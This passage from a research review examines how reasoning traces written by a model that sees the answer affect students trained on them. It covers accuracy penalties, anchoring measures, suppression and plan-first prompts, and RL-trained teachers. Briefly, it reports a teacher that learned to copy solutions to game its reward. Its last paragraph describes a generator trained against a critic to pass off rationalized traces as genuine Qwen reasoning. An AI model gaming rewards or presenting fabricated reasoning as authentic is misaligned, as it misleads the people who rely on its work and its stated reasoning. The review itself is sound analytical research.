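The penalty was 21.2 points larger for the traces with early answers. Over three runs, the average difference was 16.9 points. The traces with later answers also did some harm, so removing every trace with an early answer would only partly fix the problem.

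For the 438 problems in the first row, 48.9% of the answer-blind traces also stated the answer early, yet the student trained on them scored 94.0%, so an early answer is not harmful in itself. An answer-blind writer can state the answer early only if it can quickly find or guess it from the question, and the student can often do the same. A writer given the answer can state it early on any problem, so training on its traces probably teaches the student to produce answers before it has any basis for them.

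The researchers then edited each of the 438 traces to delete the line where the correct answer first appeared. The deleted text was typically 302 characters, or about 1.4% of the trace. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, up from 64.2% before the cut. This recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points and exceeded the score of the student trained on the traces with later answers. The size of the recovery is uncertain because 64.2% was the lowest score of three runs. The other two runs scored 66.0% and 71.8%, and the gain would be 17.0 points against the best of them. Deleting a random line of similar length would be a useful check.

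This result also narrows the claim that answer-conditioned traces are reasoned backwards. A model that could see the answer wrote all of the remaining text, yet a student could learn from most of it without much harm. The damage seems to come mostly from a short passage that the student could not have derived at that point.

### Seeing the answer and being asked to justify it

The answer-conditioned prompt included the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that reaches it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction. In one alternative, the writer was told to derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end. Two more neutral prompts, "final-check" and "out-of-band", had no instruction to work towards the answer.

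| Prompt for the writer | Student's MATH-500 score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1 | – |
| Answer shown, reach it | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Answer shown, derive first | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Answer shown, final-check | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Answer shown, out-of-band | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore comes from the request to rationalize, and only a little from seeing the answer. The two smallest penalties may be slight underestimates, because Lee and colleagues trained those students with a different memory-saving method. An answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in its one run. Against that score, the penalties would be 2.5 and 1.9 points, still far below 16.2.

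It is less clear whether neutral prompts would work as well on problems the model can't solve, where developers most want to show the answer. Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems without help, so with a neutral prompt it could largely ignore the answer and reason as usual. On a problem it can't solve, it has to use the answer to produce a trace that passes the filter.

Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, applied the same distinction to closed teachers that give only an answer and a brief solution. They ask the teacher about each step separately, and tell it to derive the step from the problem before comparing it with the earlier solution. In their example, a teacher asked to explain the answer *x* = 3 to the equation √((*x* − 1)²) = 2 can confirm it by substitution and miss the other solution, *x* = −1. Asking the teacher to derive the solution and check every case makes it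 more likely to find both.

Their students outscored students trained on explanations of the answer in all 16 combinations of two teachers, two students and four maths and programming tests. This agrees with the prompt comparison by Lee and colleagues but doesn't replicate it. The candidate answer came from the teacher and could be wrong, and the method also uses several queries per problem and discards inconsistent solutions. Any of these differences could have raised the scores.

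### Hints only where the model fails

Lee and colleagues also built a training set as in STaR, combining Qwen3-8B's correct answer-blind traces with hinted traces for the problems it had failed. The hinted traces made up 45.8% of the set. A student trained on the combined set scored 91.2% on MATH-500, 4.0 points lower than a student trained on the answer-blind traces alone (95.2%), even though the hinted traces added verified examples on new problems.

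If the harm were proportional to the share of answer-conditioned traces, the loss would be about 7.4 points (45.8% of 16.2). Lee and colleagues suggest that the hinted traces offset some of the harm because they covered problems the student couldn't yet solve. For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, hinted traces made up 27.6% of the set and lowered the score by 1.5 points.

In the original STaR experiments, hints raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 points. GPT-J was a weak model with more room to improve than Qwen3-8B, which already solved 95% of the test problems. A weak student probably benefits more from covering more questions and is harmed less, since it has less reasoning ability to lose.

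### Eight models and a forecast

Lee and colleagues repeated the main experiment with seven more reasoning models, each learning from its own traces. For each model, they also measured how much the answer-first rate rose when the writer saw the answer and was asked to reach it. This measurement requires a sample of traces but no training. All scores in the table are for MATH-500. The last column gives the penalty they predicted for four of the models before testing the trained students.

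| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Untrained | Answer-blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Penalty | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
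| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | |

The accuracy penalty ranges from 1.2 to 29.8 points and correlates at 0.96 with the rise in the answer-first rate. A linear fit across the eight models gives about one point of lost accuracy for each point of increase in that rate. All four predictions were slightly too low, by at most 5.4 points. A developer could therefore use a small sample of traces to judge how risky a particular writer and prompt are before training a model.

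The correlation comes from only eight models, however, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Stronger models also tended to lose more, but the correlation remained strong after the researchers accounted for this. They excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students fell below 5% accuracy, which left no meaningful penalty to compare with the forecast. Its answer-first rate had risen by 45.5 points, the most of any model they tried.

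Six of the eight rows each come from a single training run, which can be misleading. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on traces written by Qwen3-8B, the penalty in three runs was 16.8, 4.0 and −0.2 points. The result was clearer with a larger student, Qwen3-8B, which lost 14.8 points when it learned from answer-conditioned instead of answer-blind traces by Llama-Nemotron-8B, and 10.2 points with traces by GLM-Z1-9B. So the harm occurs even when a different model wrote the traces.

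DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the smallest penalty in the table, but that doesn't show answer-conditioned traces were harmless. Training on answer-blind traces also lowered its score, by 12 points, so the recipe failed for that model with either kind of trace. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score rose from 79.6% to 82.4% with answer-conditioned traces and to 89.7% with answer-blind ones. A student can therefore reason better after training on answer-conditioned traces than it did before, but still worse than it would have with answer-blind traces.

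Most of the other models scored above 90% before training and had little to gain. Even a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the ready-made solutions in the source dataset scored only 90.8%. Some of the penalty could therefore come from the general risk of training a strong model on text unlike its own, but that would not explain why deleting a single line helped so much.

### The multiple-choice result

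Lee and colleagues found that training on answer-conditioned traces did not measurably lower scores on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer-conditioned student scored 40.2% and the answer-blind student 37.6%. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the answer-conditioned student scored 54.0% and the answer-blind student 54.8%. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to tasks where a model has to derive an answer instead of selecting one.

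The model's scores before fine-tuning make this conclusion doubtful. Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in this setup, whereas Peng and colleagues report 58.1% for the same model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 62.0% with written reasoning switched on and 39.3% with it off. The MMLU baseline of 54.9% also looks low, since Qwen3-14B, the next larger model, scores 88.6% on a corrected version of that test.

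The baseline of 41.9% is close to the score without written reasoning. If the models wrote little reasoning on these tests, or if the scoring program often failed to read their answers, the tests could not have detected damage to written reasoning. Many GPQA-Diamond questions require several steps of scientific reasoning or calculation, even though they are multiple-choice.

### Results that seem to disagree

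Peng and colleagues found large losses with a prompt they call neutral. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 100,000 chatbot queries with answer-conditioned traces written by a much larger Qwen3 model. The 8B model's score fell from 58.1% to 49.5% on GPQA-Diamond and from 70.0% to 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. A larger student, Qwen3-32B, lost 3.5 points on GPQA-Diamond and 16.6 on the AIME. These results seem to conflict with the absence of a multiple-choice penalty and with the small losses from neutral prompts in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

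However, the two groups mean different things by "neutral". Peng and colleagues' prompt asks for a solution and then a detailed explanation of how to get from the question to that solution. This is closer to the request to rationalize that caused most of the harm for Lee and colleagues. These tests also did not include a student trained on answer-blind traces for the same queries. Peng and colleagues note that their chat data contained little comparable maths, so training on it could have lowered the AIME score no matter how the traces were written.

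Another of their experiments does include answer-blind traces. Training on a strong model's ordinary reasoning and responses to 16,000 queries gave a score of 45.2 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, while training on answer-conditioned traces gave 44.0. With a different teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. The final responses differed as well as the traces, so the gaps may not be due to the traces alone, but the results suggest that answer-conditioning hurts open-ended chat much less than difficult maths.

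*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in the opposite direction. The researchers compared two versions of Qwen3-8B trained on MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several supplied passages. One version trained only on the model's own correct answer-blind traces. The other also trained on hinted traces for questions the model had failed, as in STaR. The researchers tested both on MuSiQue, two other multi-hop datasets (2Wiki and HotpotQA), and QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about long texts.

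| Training data | Training questions | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Answers without traces | 4,000 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Own correct traces | 1,466 | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Own correct traces and hinted traces | 3,671 | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Answer-blind traces from Qwen3-14B | 2,477 | 54.6 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

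Adding hinted traces raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on the three multi-hop tests and lowered it by 4 points on QuALITY, which had only 300 test questions. Three other student models also improved on MuSiQue and 2Wiki. This is good evidence that a training set with hinted traces can be better than a smaller set without them.

This experiment doesn't show that hinted traces are better to learn from than answer-blind traces for the same questions. The hints produced two and a half times as many training questions by adding the ones the student had found hard. All students received the same amount of training, so the student with 1,466 questions was trained on each one more than five times, compared with about twice for the larger set. Answer-blind traces from a stronger model did better than the hinted set on three of the four tests, with a third fewer questions.

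The hint Li and colleagues gave, the correct answer in brackets after the question, was also milder than Lee and colleagues' request. Li and colleagues' student started from a low score, wrote at most 1,024 tokens, and could find the facts it needed in the supplied passages, so it relied less on long derivations that the hint could damage. HEAL's gains from answer-conditioned traces, described earlier, also came with extra training problems that the teacher seldom solved unaided. For such problems, the realistic alternative to an answer-conditioned trace is often no trace at all, and the matched set of 935 problems doesn't test that comparison.

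## Can the model that writes the trace be made to disregard the answer?

A developer who has to show the answer to the model writing the trace can tell it to keep the answer out of its reasoning. Peng and colleagues tested this instruction on chat queries. The traces repeated slightly fewer of the answer's words, but one measure of their dependence on the answer went up.

### Three measures of anchoring

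The "answers" in this study are whole chatbot responses, so a trace can borrow from them in several ways, three of which Peng and colleagues measure. As before, *x* is the question and *z* is the trace, but *y* is now the response included in the prompt to the model that writes the trace.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the response's words that also appear in the trace in the same order:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{LCS}(z, y)}{|y|}$$

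LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the response is "The twelve pens cost eight pounds" and the trace is "Twelve pens make four groups, and four groups cost eight pounds". They share five of the response's six words in order, so the score is 0.83. The final version of the measure filters out words from the question, such as "pens". A writer can lower this score just by paraphrasing.

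Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about its next token when the response is visible. The researchers run a finished trace through the model with and without the response in the prompt, and compare the entropy *H* at each position:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|z|} \sum_t \left[ H(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid x, y, z_{<t}) \right], \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

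Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. To save computation, only five positions are sampled: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through the trace.

Suppose a trace about the pens has reached "so the total is £" at the 75% mark. From the question and the trace so far, the model gives 8 a probability of 0.5, 6 a probability of 0.25, and 4 and 12 a probability of 0.125 each. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. With £8 in the prompt, the model gives 8 a probability of 0.9 and 6 a probability of 0.1, so the entropy drops by 1.28 bits to 0.47. If the drops at the other four positions are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.07, the trace scores 2.00 / 5 = 0.40. A student has to write the same trace without the response, so a high score means the text is harder for the student to predict than it was for the writer.

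Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and measures how far the trace gives the response away. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token of the response:

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left( \frac{\ell(y \mid x, z) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\ell(y \mid x)} \right)$$

If ℓ is −2 bits given the question alone and −1.5 bits after the trace, the trace removes a quarter of the surprise, so it scores 0.25. Clipping keeps the score between 0 and 1.

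A low score on this measure isn't always good, because correct arithmetic about the pens should make £8 almost certain and so score close to 1. The measure makes more sense for long chat responses, where a trace can outline a good reply without settling its exact content. None of the three measures tests whether the trace is true.

### Ordering the writer to hide the answer

Like the neutral prompt, the suppression prompt requests a solution and then an explanation, but it adds an order, repeated three times, not to state or hint at anything from the solution in the explanation. A stronger version also forbids any sign of having peeked and includes a threat of punishment by "the Almighty Ruler".

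The table gives scores for traces written by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, including traces from the researchers' own method, in which the model writes a plan first. The researchers rescaled each measure so that 0 is the average for traces written without the response and 50 is the median of the four methods.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
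| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Suppression lowered word overlap by 1.7 points and raised trajectory anchoring by 5.0. It also slightly reduced how much the trace revealed. Entropy can miss some influence, because the response might move the model from near-certainty about £6 to near-certainty about £8 without changing it. But the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the two next-token distributions directly, was also slightly higher for both suppression prompts than for the neutral one.

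The rise is small and depends on the model and the prompt's wording. Before rescaling, trajectory anchoring was 2.3 for traces written without the response, 31.5 with the neutral prompt and 34.7 with the suppression prompt, so nearly all of the dependence was already present with the neutral prompt. With Qwen3-8B, suppression raised the rescaled score only from 49.6 to 50.8. Two other suppression prompts gave slightly lower trajectory scores than the neutral prompt, although their traces revealed more of the response.

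The finding has also changed between versions of the paper. In a February 2026 preprint, suppression raised probabilistic anchoring from 37.0 to 43.6 and also raised "entropic anchoring", a measure of how uncertainty varies over a trace. Peng and colleagues later dropped the entropic measure, partly because it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with trace length. When they recalculated it against traces written without the response, ordinary suppression no longer raised it. Probabilistic anchoring no longer rose either. Their abstract on the conference website still describes the earlier result. The main evidence that suppression backfires is now trajectory anchoring, a measure they adopted after the earlier evidence had weakened.

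An outside judge, GPT-5.4, also did not detect the effect when it scored a sample of 500 examples for how much each trace seemed to depend on the response. The average score was 4.48 with the neutral prompt and 4.38 with suppression, where lower is better. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from trajectory anchoring.

### The white bear

Peng and colleagues explain the rise by analogy with human thought suppression. According to ironic process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner set out in 1994, people who try not to think of a white bear find the thought harder to avoid because they have to keep checking for it. A model told to hide a response might likewise need to keep representing it to avoid writing it.

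They call this a hypothesis and propose three tests, which they leave to future work. If the hypothesis is right, then under suppression the model should attend more to the response while writing the trace, a simple classifier should detect features of the response more accurately from the model's internal activations, and altering those activations should change the trace more.

Related experiments give the analogy mixed support. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told models not to mention a concept and then added distracting text. The forbidden concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction, and this rebound was larger when the distracting text was longer or related in meaning. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested how well a concept could be recovered from a model's internal representations.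 Recovery was best when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, weaker when the prompt said to suppress it, and far weaker when the concept was absent.

The second comparison is the closer match, because the neutral prompt also shows the response to the model writing the trace. It suggests that telling a model to suppress something reduces its presence without removing it, which would not explain a rise above the neutral prompt. Some individual attention heads did respond more strongly to suppression than to plain mention, so in parts of a model, suppression may increase the thing's presence beyond what plain mention does.

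Vague writing could also explain the rise in trajectory anchoring. A model that is not allowed to hint at its conclusion might write "the deciding factor here is" and continue with something general. Many continuations are plausible at that point given only the question, but fewer are plausible once the response is known. The trace would therefore score higher even if the model relied on the response no more than before.

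### Writing a plan first

The alternative that Peng and colleagues propose is Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR). It replaces the prohibition with a task:

1. The model reads the question and the response and writes a plan of 6 to 12 short lines.
2. Each line starts with one of eight labels, which stand for planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtracking, reflection and branching. A second mark shows whether the step needs much detail.
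3. The rest of the line names an operation without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5".
4. The model then writes the trace, with one paragraph for each line of the plan.

A shortened plan for the pens might look like this:

- *Planning:* establish what the offer covers.
- *Inference:* find how many groups the pens form.
- *Inference:* multiply the number of groups by the price of a group.
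- *Evaluation:* check that the groups account for every pen.

Neither 4 nor £8 appears in it. But a plan could just as easily include "subtract the free pens", and the model would then write a well-organized trace with the same false claim.

The labels limit how much a plan can reveal. A choice among eight labels carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. For a plan *S* with a fixed number of steps *n*, Peng and colleagues prove that

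$$I(y; S \mid x) \le n \log_2 8 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i$$

where *I* is the information that the plan carries about the response and ε<sub>*i*</sub> limits what the wording of step *i* can add. The labels of a ten-step plan carry at most 30 bits, which is very little compared with a response of several paragraphs. An AIME answer, however, is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 10 bits are enough to identify it. The bound therefore offers little protection for short answers. It also covers only the plan. The response is still in the prompt when the model writes the trace, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its content can pass directly into the trace at that stage.

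Planning lowered all three scores. The share of traces below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38.0% with the neutral prompt to 54.8% with planning. Almost all the traces (98.9%) still addressed the same request and led to the same kind of reply, so the lower scores don't come from traces going off topic.

But much of the dependence remained. The unscaled trajectory score fell from 31.5 to 22.8, still about ten times the 2.3 for traces written without the response. When the researchers kept the question and swapped in a different response, the content words of the new trace changed nearly as much with a plan (0.86) as without one (0.90). Plan-guided traces also revealed more of the response in their first quarter than neutral traces did, but less by the end. This could matter because Lee and colleagues found that early answers were harmful in maths.

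One measure can also fall while another rises. In one variant, each paragraph had to follow its line of the plan more closely and work through some local uncertainty. Trajectory anchoring fell further, from 33.3 to 27.8, but probabilistic anchoring rose from 40.8 to 44.1.

### Training a teacher to plan

Models that received only the SSR prompt sometimes left out labels or put results in the plan. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a teacher in the format, and call this version Distilled SSR (SSR-D):

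1. Qwen3-Max writes reference reasoning for a set of questions and responses.
2. Qwen3-235B-Instruct divides the reasoning into steps, labels them, and rewrites them as an abstract plan.
3. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-235B-Instruct on these examples, so that it learns to write a plan and then a trace.
4. This teacher writes plans and traces for another 100,000 questions and responses, and the students train on them.

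The training loss has one term for the plan and one for the trace that follows it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(S \mid x, y) - \log p(z \mid x, y, S)$$

Peng and colleagues print this loss for the students too, although a student has no response *y* to read when it takes a test.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores after training on 100,000 chat queries with each kind of trace. Besides ArenaHard, the tests are EQ-Bench 3 for emotional understanding, IFEval for following checkable instructions such as length limits, and MultiChallenge for long conversations.

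| Training traces | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench 3 | IFEval | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.8 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 35.5 |
| Stronger suppression | 52.8 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 33.0 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 39.4 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 41.2 |

Suppression slightly improved this student's scores on three tests but lowered its score on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations. The other three students also did worse on MultiChallenge and better on ArenaHard. Higher trajectory anchoring therefore doesn't reliably mean worse training data. SSR-D had the best score on every test for all four students.

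An ablation supports planning first. When the teacher mixed the plan into the reasoning instead of finishing it beforehand, Qwen3-8B's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, only 1.4 points above the score with the neutral prompt. The score fell to 55.8 when the labels were removed and to 53.4 when the descriptions of the steps were removed.

### Compared with traces written without the answer

A developer with a strong open teacher can keep the response out of the prompt. Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 16,000 queries. When the teacher wasn't shown the answer, it reasoned and responded as usual, either once or three times, in which case it chose its best attempt. They then repeated the experiment with Kimi2.5 as both teacher and judge, so scores are comparable only within a column.

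| Training traces | ArenaHard, Qwen3-Max-Preview | ArenaHard, Kimi2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind, one attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Answer-blind, best of three | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Neutral | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Suppression | 45.5 | 36.9 |
| Stronger suppression | 45.8 | 37.5 |
| SSR | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| SSR-D | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Neutral traces did slightly worse than a single answer-blind attempt, but SSR beat the best of three attempts by 1.5 points with one teacher and 0.4 with the other. SSR-D beat it by 8.4 and 4.8 points.

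The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. Qwen3-Max produced the main dataset's reference responses by drafting, scoring and combining several candidates over multiple rounds. If the 16,000 queries came with responses of that kind, students in the answer-conditioned arms learned from more polished replies than students in the answer-blind arms, and ArenaHard scores are based on the reply. SSR-D also had the advantage of a teacher trained on Qwen3-Max's reference reasoning. A fairer test would give every student the same final responses and include a teacher fine-tuned on the same reference reasoning without the plans.

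### The fall on AIME

The fall in competition maths scores described earlier occurred with every kind of answer-conditioned trace. The scores below are for AIME 2025 after training on the 100,000 chat queries.

| Training traces | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Neutral | 33.3 | 56.7 |
| Suppression | 35.0 | 52.5 |
| Stronger suppression | 33.3 | 49.2 |
| SSR | 40.0 | 56.7 |
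| SSR-D | 44.2 | 59.2 |

Peng and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's fall with neutral traces as a sign that such traces "actively teach harmful reasoning patterns". The experiment can't establish this, because it has no answer-blind arm and the chat data lacks comparable maths.

The amount of training and the length of the traces could also contribute. The students made up to four passes through 100,000 examples, while Lee and colleagues used one pass through 935. In the anchoring tests, neutral and plan-guided traces averaged fewer than 400 tokens, whereas Lee and colleagues' answer-blind maths traces had a median length of 24,700 characters, or several thousand tokens. If the training traces were as short as those in the anchoring tests, the students may have learned to stop reasoning long before finishing a hard problem.

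Answer-conditioning probably caused some of the loss. With the same chat data, SSR-D recovered 10.9 of the 36.7 points that Qwen3-8B lost with neutral traces. In the matched comparison by Lee and colleagues, answer-conditioning also lowered scores on AIME problems by 27 points. But SSR-D still left Qwen3-8B 25.8 points below its score before training, and for Qwen3-32B the SSR prompt did no better than the neutral one. The test has only 30 problems, so small differences between methods mean little.

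### Why telling the writer to derive the answer can still help

Lee and colleagues found that telling the model to derive the answer first removed most of the harm on MATH-500. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that suppression backfires, because the two experiments gave the model different instructions.

The derive-first prompt told the model to work the problem out from scratch and let it state the answer at the end. The suppression prompt still asked the model to present a solution and then explain it, but banned any mention of the solution in the explanation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage came from asking the model to reach a known answer, so banning mention of the solution while still asking the model to justify it leaves the main problem in place.

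The length of the answer also affects whether the model writing the trace can disregard it. A maths answer is usually a short expression, and the model in the experiments by Lee and colleagues could ignore it until the end because it could solve all the problems unaided. A chat response of several paragraphs already contains the facts, order and emphasis that the trace is supposed to arrive at. The model can't derive that exact text independently, so it has to use the response to guide the trace.

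The studies also measured different outcomes. Lee and colleagues measured students' accuracy and how early the traces stated the answer. With derive-first, 36.0% of traces stated it in their first fifth, about halfway between the rates for answer-blind traces and for traces written with the request to reach the answer. Peng and colleagues' claim about suppression is about the writer's token-by-token uncertainty. On the most comparable measures, the two studies' results partly agree, since suppression also reduced visible copying and slightly raised ArenaHard scores. Neither study measured trajectory anchoring in derive-first traces or tried the suppression prompt on the matched maths problems. A derive-first trace could depend on the answer in ways that its wording doesn't show and still be good training data.

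Developers already combine instructions not to rely on the answer with instructions not to mention it. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li and colleagues prompt a teacher model with the correct answer and a student's faulty reasoning about a set of documents. They describe the answer as "a checking hint, not evidence", tell the teacher to derive it from the documents, and warn against inventing facts to justify it. They also forbid the teacher to mention that it was given the answer. The earlier instructions limit what the teacher may rely on, and a reader can check the result against the documents, but the ban on mentioning the answer only hides the reason to check.

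## Can a model trained to explain known solutions teach better than a stronger model?

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model to write traces that a student can learn from, rather than only prompting it to do so. This teacher has 7 billion parameters and can solve few hard problems by itself, but students trained on its explanations scored as well as, or slightly better than, students trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

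Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for solving a problem, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Cetin and colleagues argue that a teacher doesn't need to be able to solve problems whose solutions are already known. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher (RLT) receives the question and a full written solution, and writes a step-by-step explanation connecting them. The researchers then place the explanation before the solution and label it as the student's thinking. Every training example therefore ends in the recorded solution, whatever the explanation says, and the method uses no correctness filter.

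### The two parts of the reward

Write *q* for the question, *s* for the solution and *t* for the explanation. The solution term measures how probable a student model finds the tokens of the solution after reading the question and the explanation:

$$r_{\text{SS}} = \text{avg}_i \log p_{\text{student}}(s_i \mid q, t, s_{<i}) + \alpha \min_i \log p_{\text{student}}(s_i \mid q, t, s_{<i})$$

The divergence term checks whether the student could have expected the explanation itself. At each position it compares the teacher's next-token probabilities, given the question and solution, with the student's, given only the question:

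$$D_j = \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid q, s, t_{<j}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid q, t_{<j})\right), \qquad r_{\text{KL}} = \text{avg}_j\, D_j + \alpha \max_j D_j$$

The reward is the solution term minus a multiple of the divergence term:

$$r = r_{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{KL}}$$

Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

With the solution term alone, the best strategy is to repeat the solution, because a model can easily predict text it has just read. Suppose one explanation of the twelve pens copies the recorded solution, and another divides the pens into groups and multiplies. The table uses invented values and omits the small minimum and maximum terms.

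| Explanation | Average log-probability of the solution | Average divergence | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the solution | −0.05 | 0.60 | −1.85 |
| Groups the pens and multiplies | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

Copying scores higher on the solution term. But its divergence is high, because a student given only the question assigns a low probability to an explanation that opens with £8, while the teacher assigns it a probability close to 1. Copying therefore scores lower overall.

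The minimum and maximum keep a bad step from being averaged out when the teacher writes a long text. If one token has a divergence of 5 and the rest have none, the average is 0.1 over 50 tokens and 0.01 over 500, but the maximum is 5 in both cases.

RAVR's training objective, described earlier, has much the same two parts, but RAVR uses them to improve a model's own reasoning rather than to train a teacher that writes data for other models.

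### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

The problems came from a public dataset of about 17,000 maths and coding questions with written solutions. Bespoke Labs had paired them with DeepSeek-R1 traces, which it filtered and cleaned. Cetin and colleagues replaced only the traces and fine-tuned students with the same settings.

| Student | Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
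| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 |
| | Processed DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 |
| | RLT | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| | Processed DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| | RLT | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each 3.3-point lead is one problem. The MATH-500 leads are four problems for the smaller student and two for the larger. The smaller student's lead on GPQA-Diamond is nine of 198 questions, about one standard error if the errors of the two students being compared are independent. Each student answered each problem once. No single difference in the table is convincing, though all six favour the RLT.

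The gaps were wider when the students trained on traces for a random 1,000 of the problems. The 32B student solved 60.0% of AIME 2024 with RLT traces and 46.7% with R1 traces, a difference of four problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 7B student did slightly worse with RLT traces (34.6% against 36.1%). A cautious interpretation is that the small teacher's traces were at least as useful as R1's for these students.

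The small teacher's training also relied partly on R1. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers briefly fine-tuned it on Bespoke's R1 traces to teach it the format. The student model that scored its explanations had also learned from those traces. For the 32B students, the researchers generated up to 16 explanations per problem to find one that fitted the length limit.

In another experiment, which compared 7B teachers, a model trained to explain solutions taught much better than one trained to solve problems. The researchers trained the solver with ordinary reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the solver's traces, and then gave that copy its own round of reinforcement learning. The copy averaged 38.6% on the three tests, or 43.9% when GPT-4.1-mini had cleaned up the traces. Starting from RLT traces gave 50.5%, and starting from R1 traces gave 48.3%.

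### What each part of the reward contributes

Cetin and colleagues trained new teachers with parts of the reward removed. The 7B student averaged 49.5% on the three tests when its teacher was trained with the full reward. It averaged 34.1% when the teacher's reward lacked the divergence term, which is below the 39.2% it scored before any training. The teacher trained without the term had learned to repeat the solution. For a problem about the fewest sheets needed to print a document double-sided, its thinking was a copy of the written solution, including the headings and code.

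Removing only the minimum and maximum lowered the average to 47.4%, still above the 46.6% from R1 traces. The explanations became nearly twice as long as R1's and contained many repeated checks, as expected from the dilution argument.

Before the teacher had any reinforcement learning, the reward also predicted which of its traces would be useful. The researchers sampled 16 traces per problem from the teacher at that stage, ranked them by reward, and trained one student on each rank. Rank correlated with student performance at above 0.89. The top-ranked traces gave 90% of the improvement that R1's traces gave, so choosing well among ordinary answer-conditioned traces may account for much of the benefit.

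### Rewriting a stronger model's reasoning

In *TraceForge*, Wang keeps a strong model's answers and replaces its reasoning. He trains a generator from the Qwen family on 10,000 Qwen3.8-Max conversations to reconstruct the reasoning from the rest of the conversation, including the answer. He also trains a critic to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones, and trains the generator against it. Given another model's answer, the generator writes a trace that leads to it in Qwen's style.

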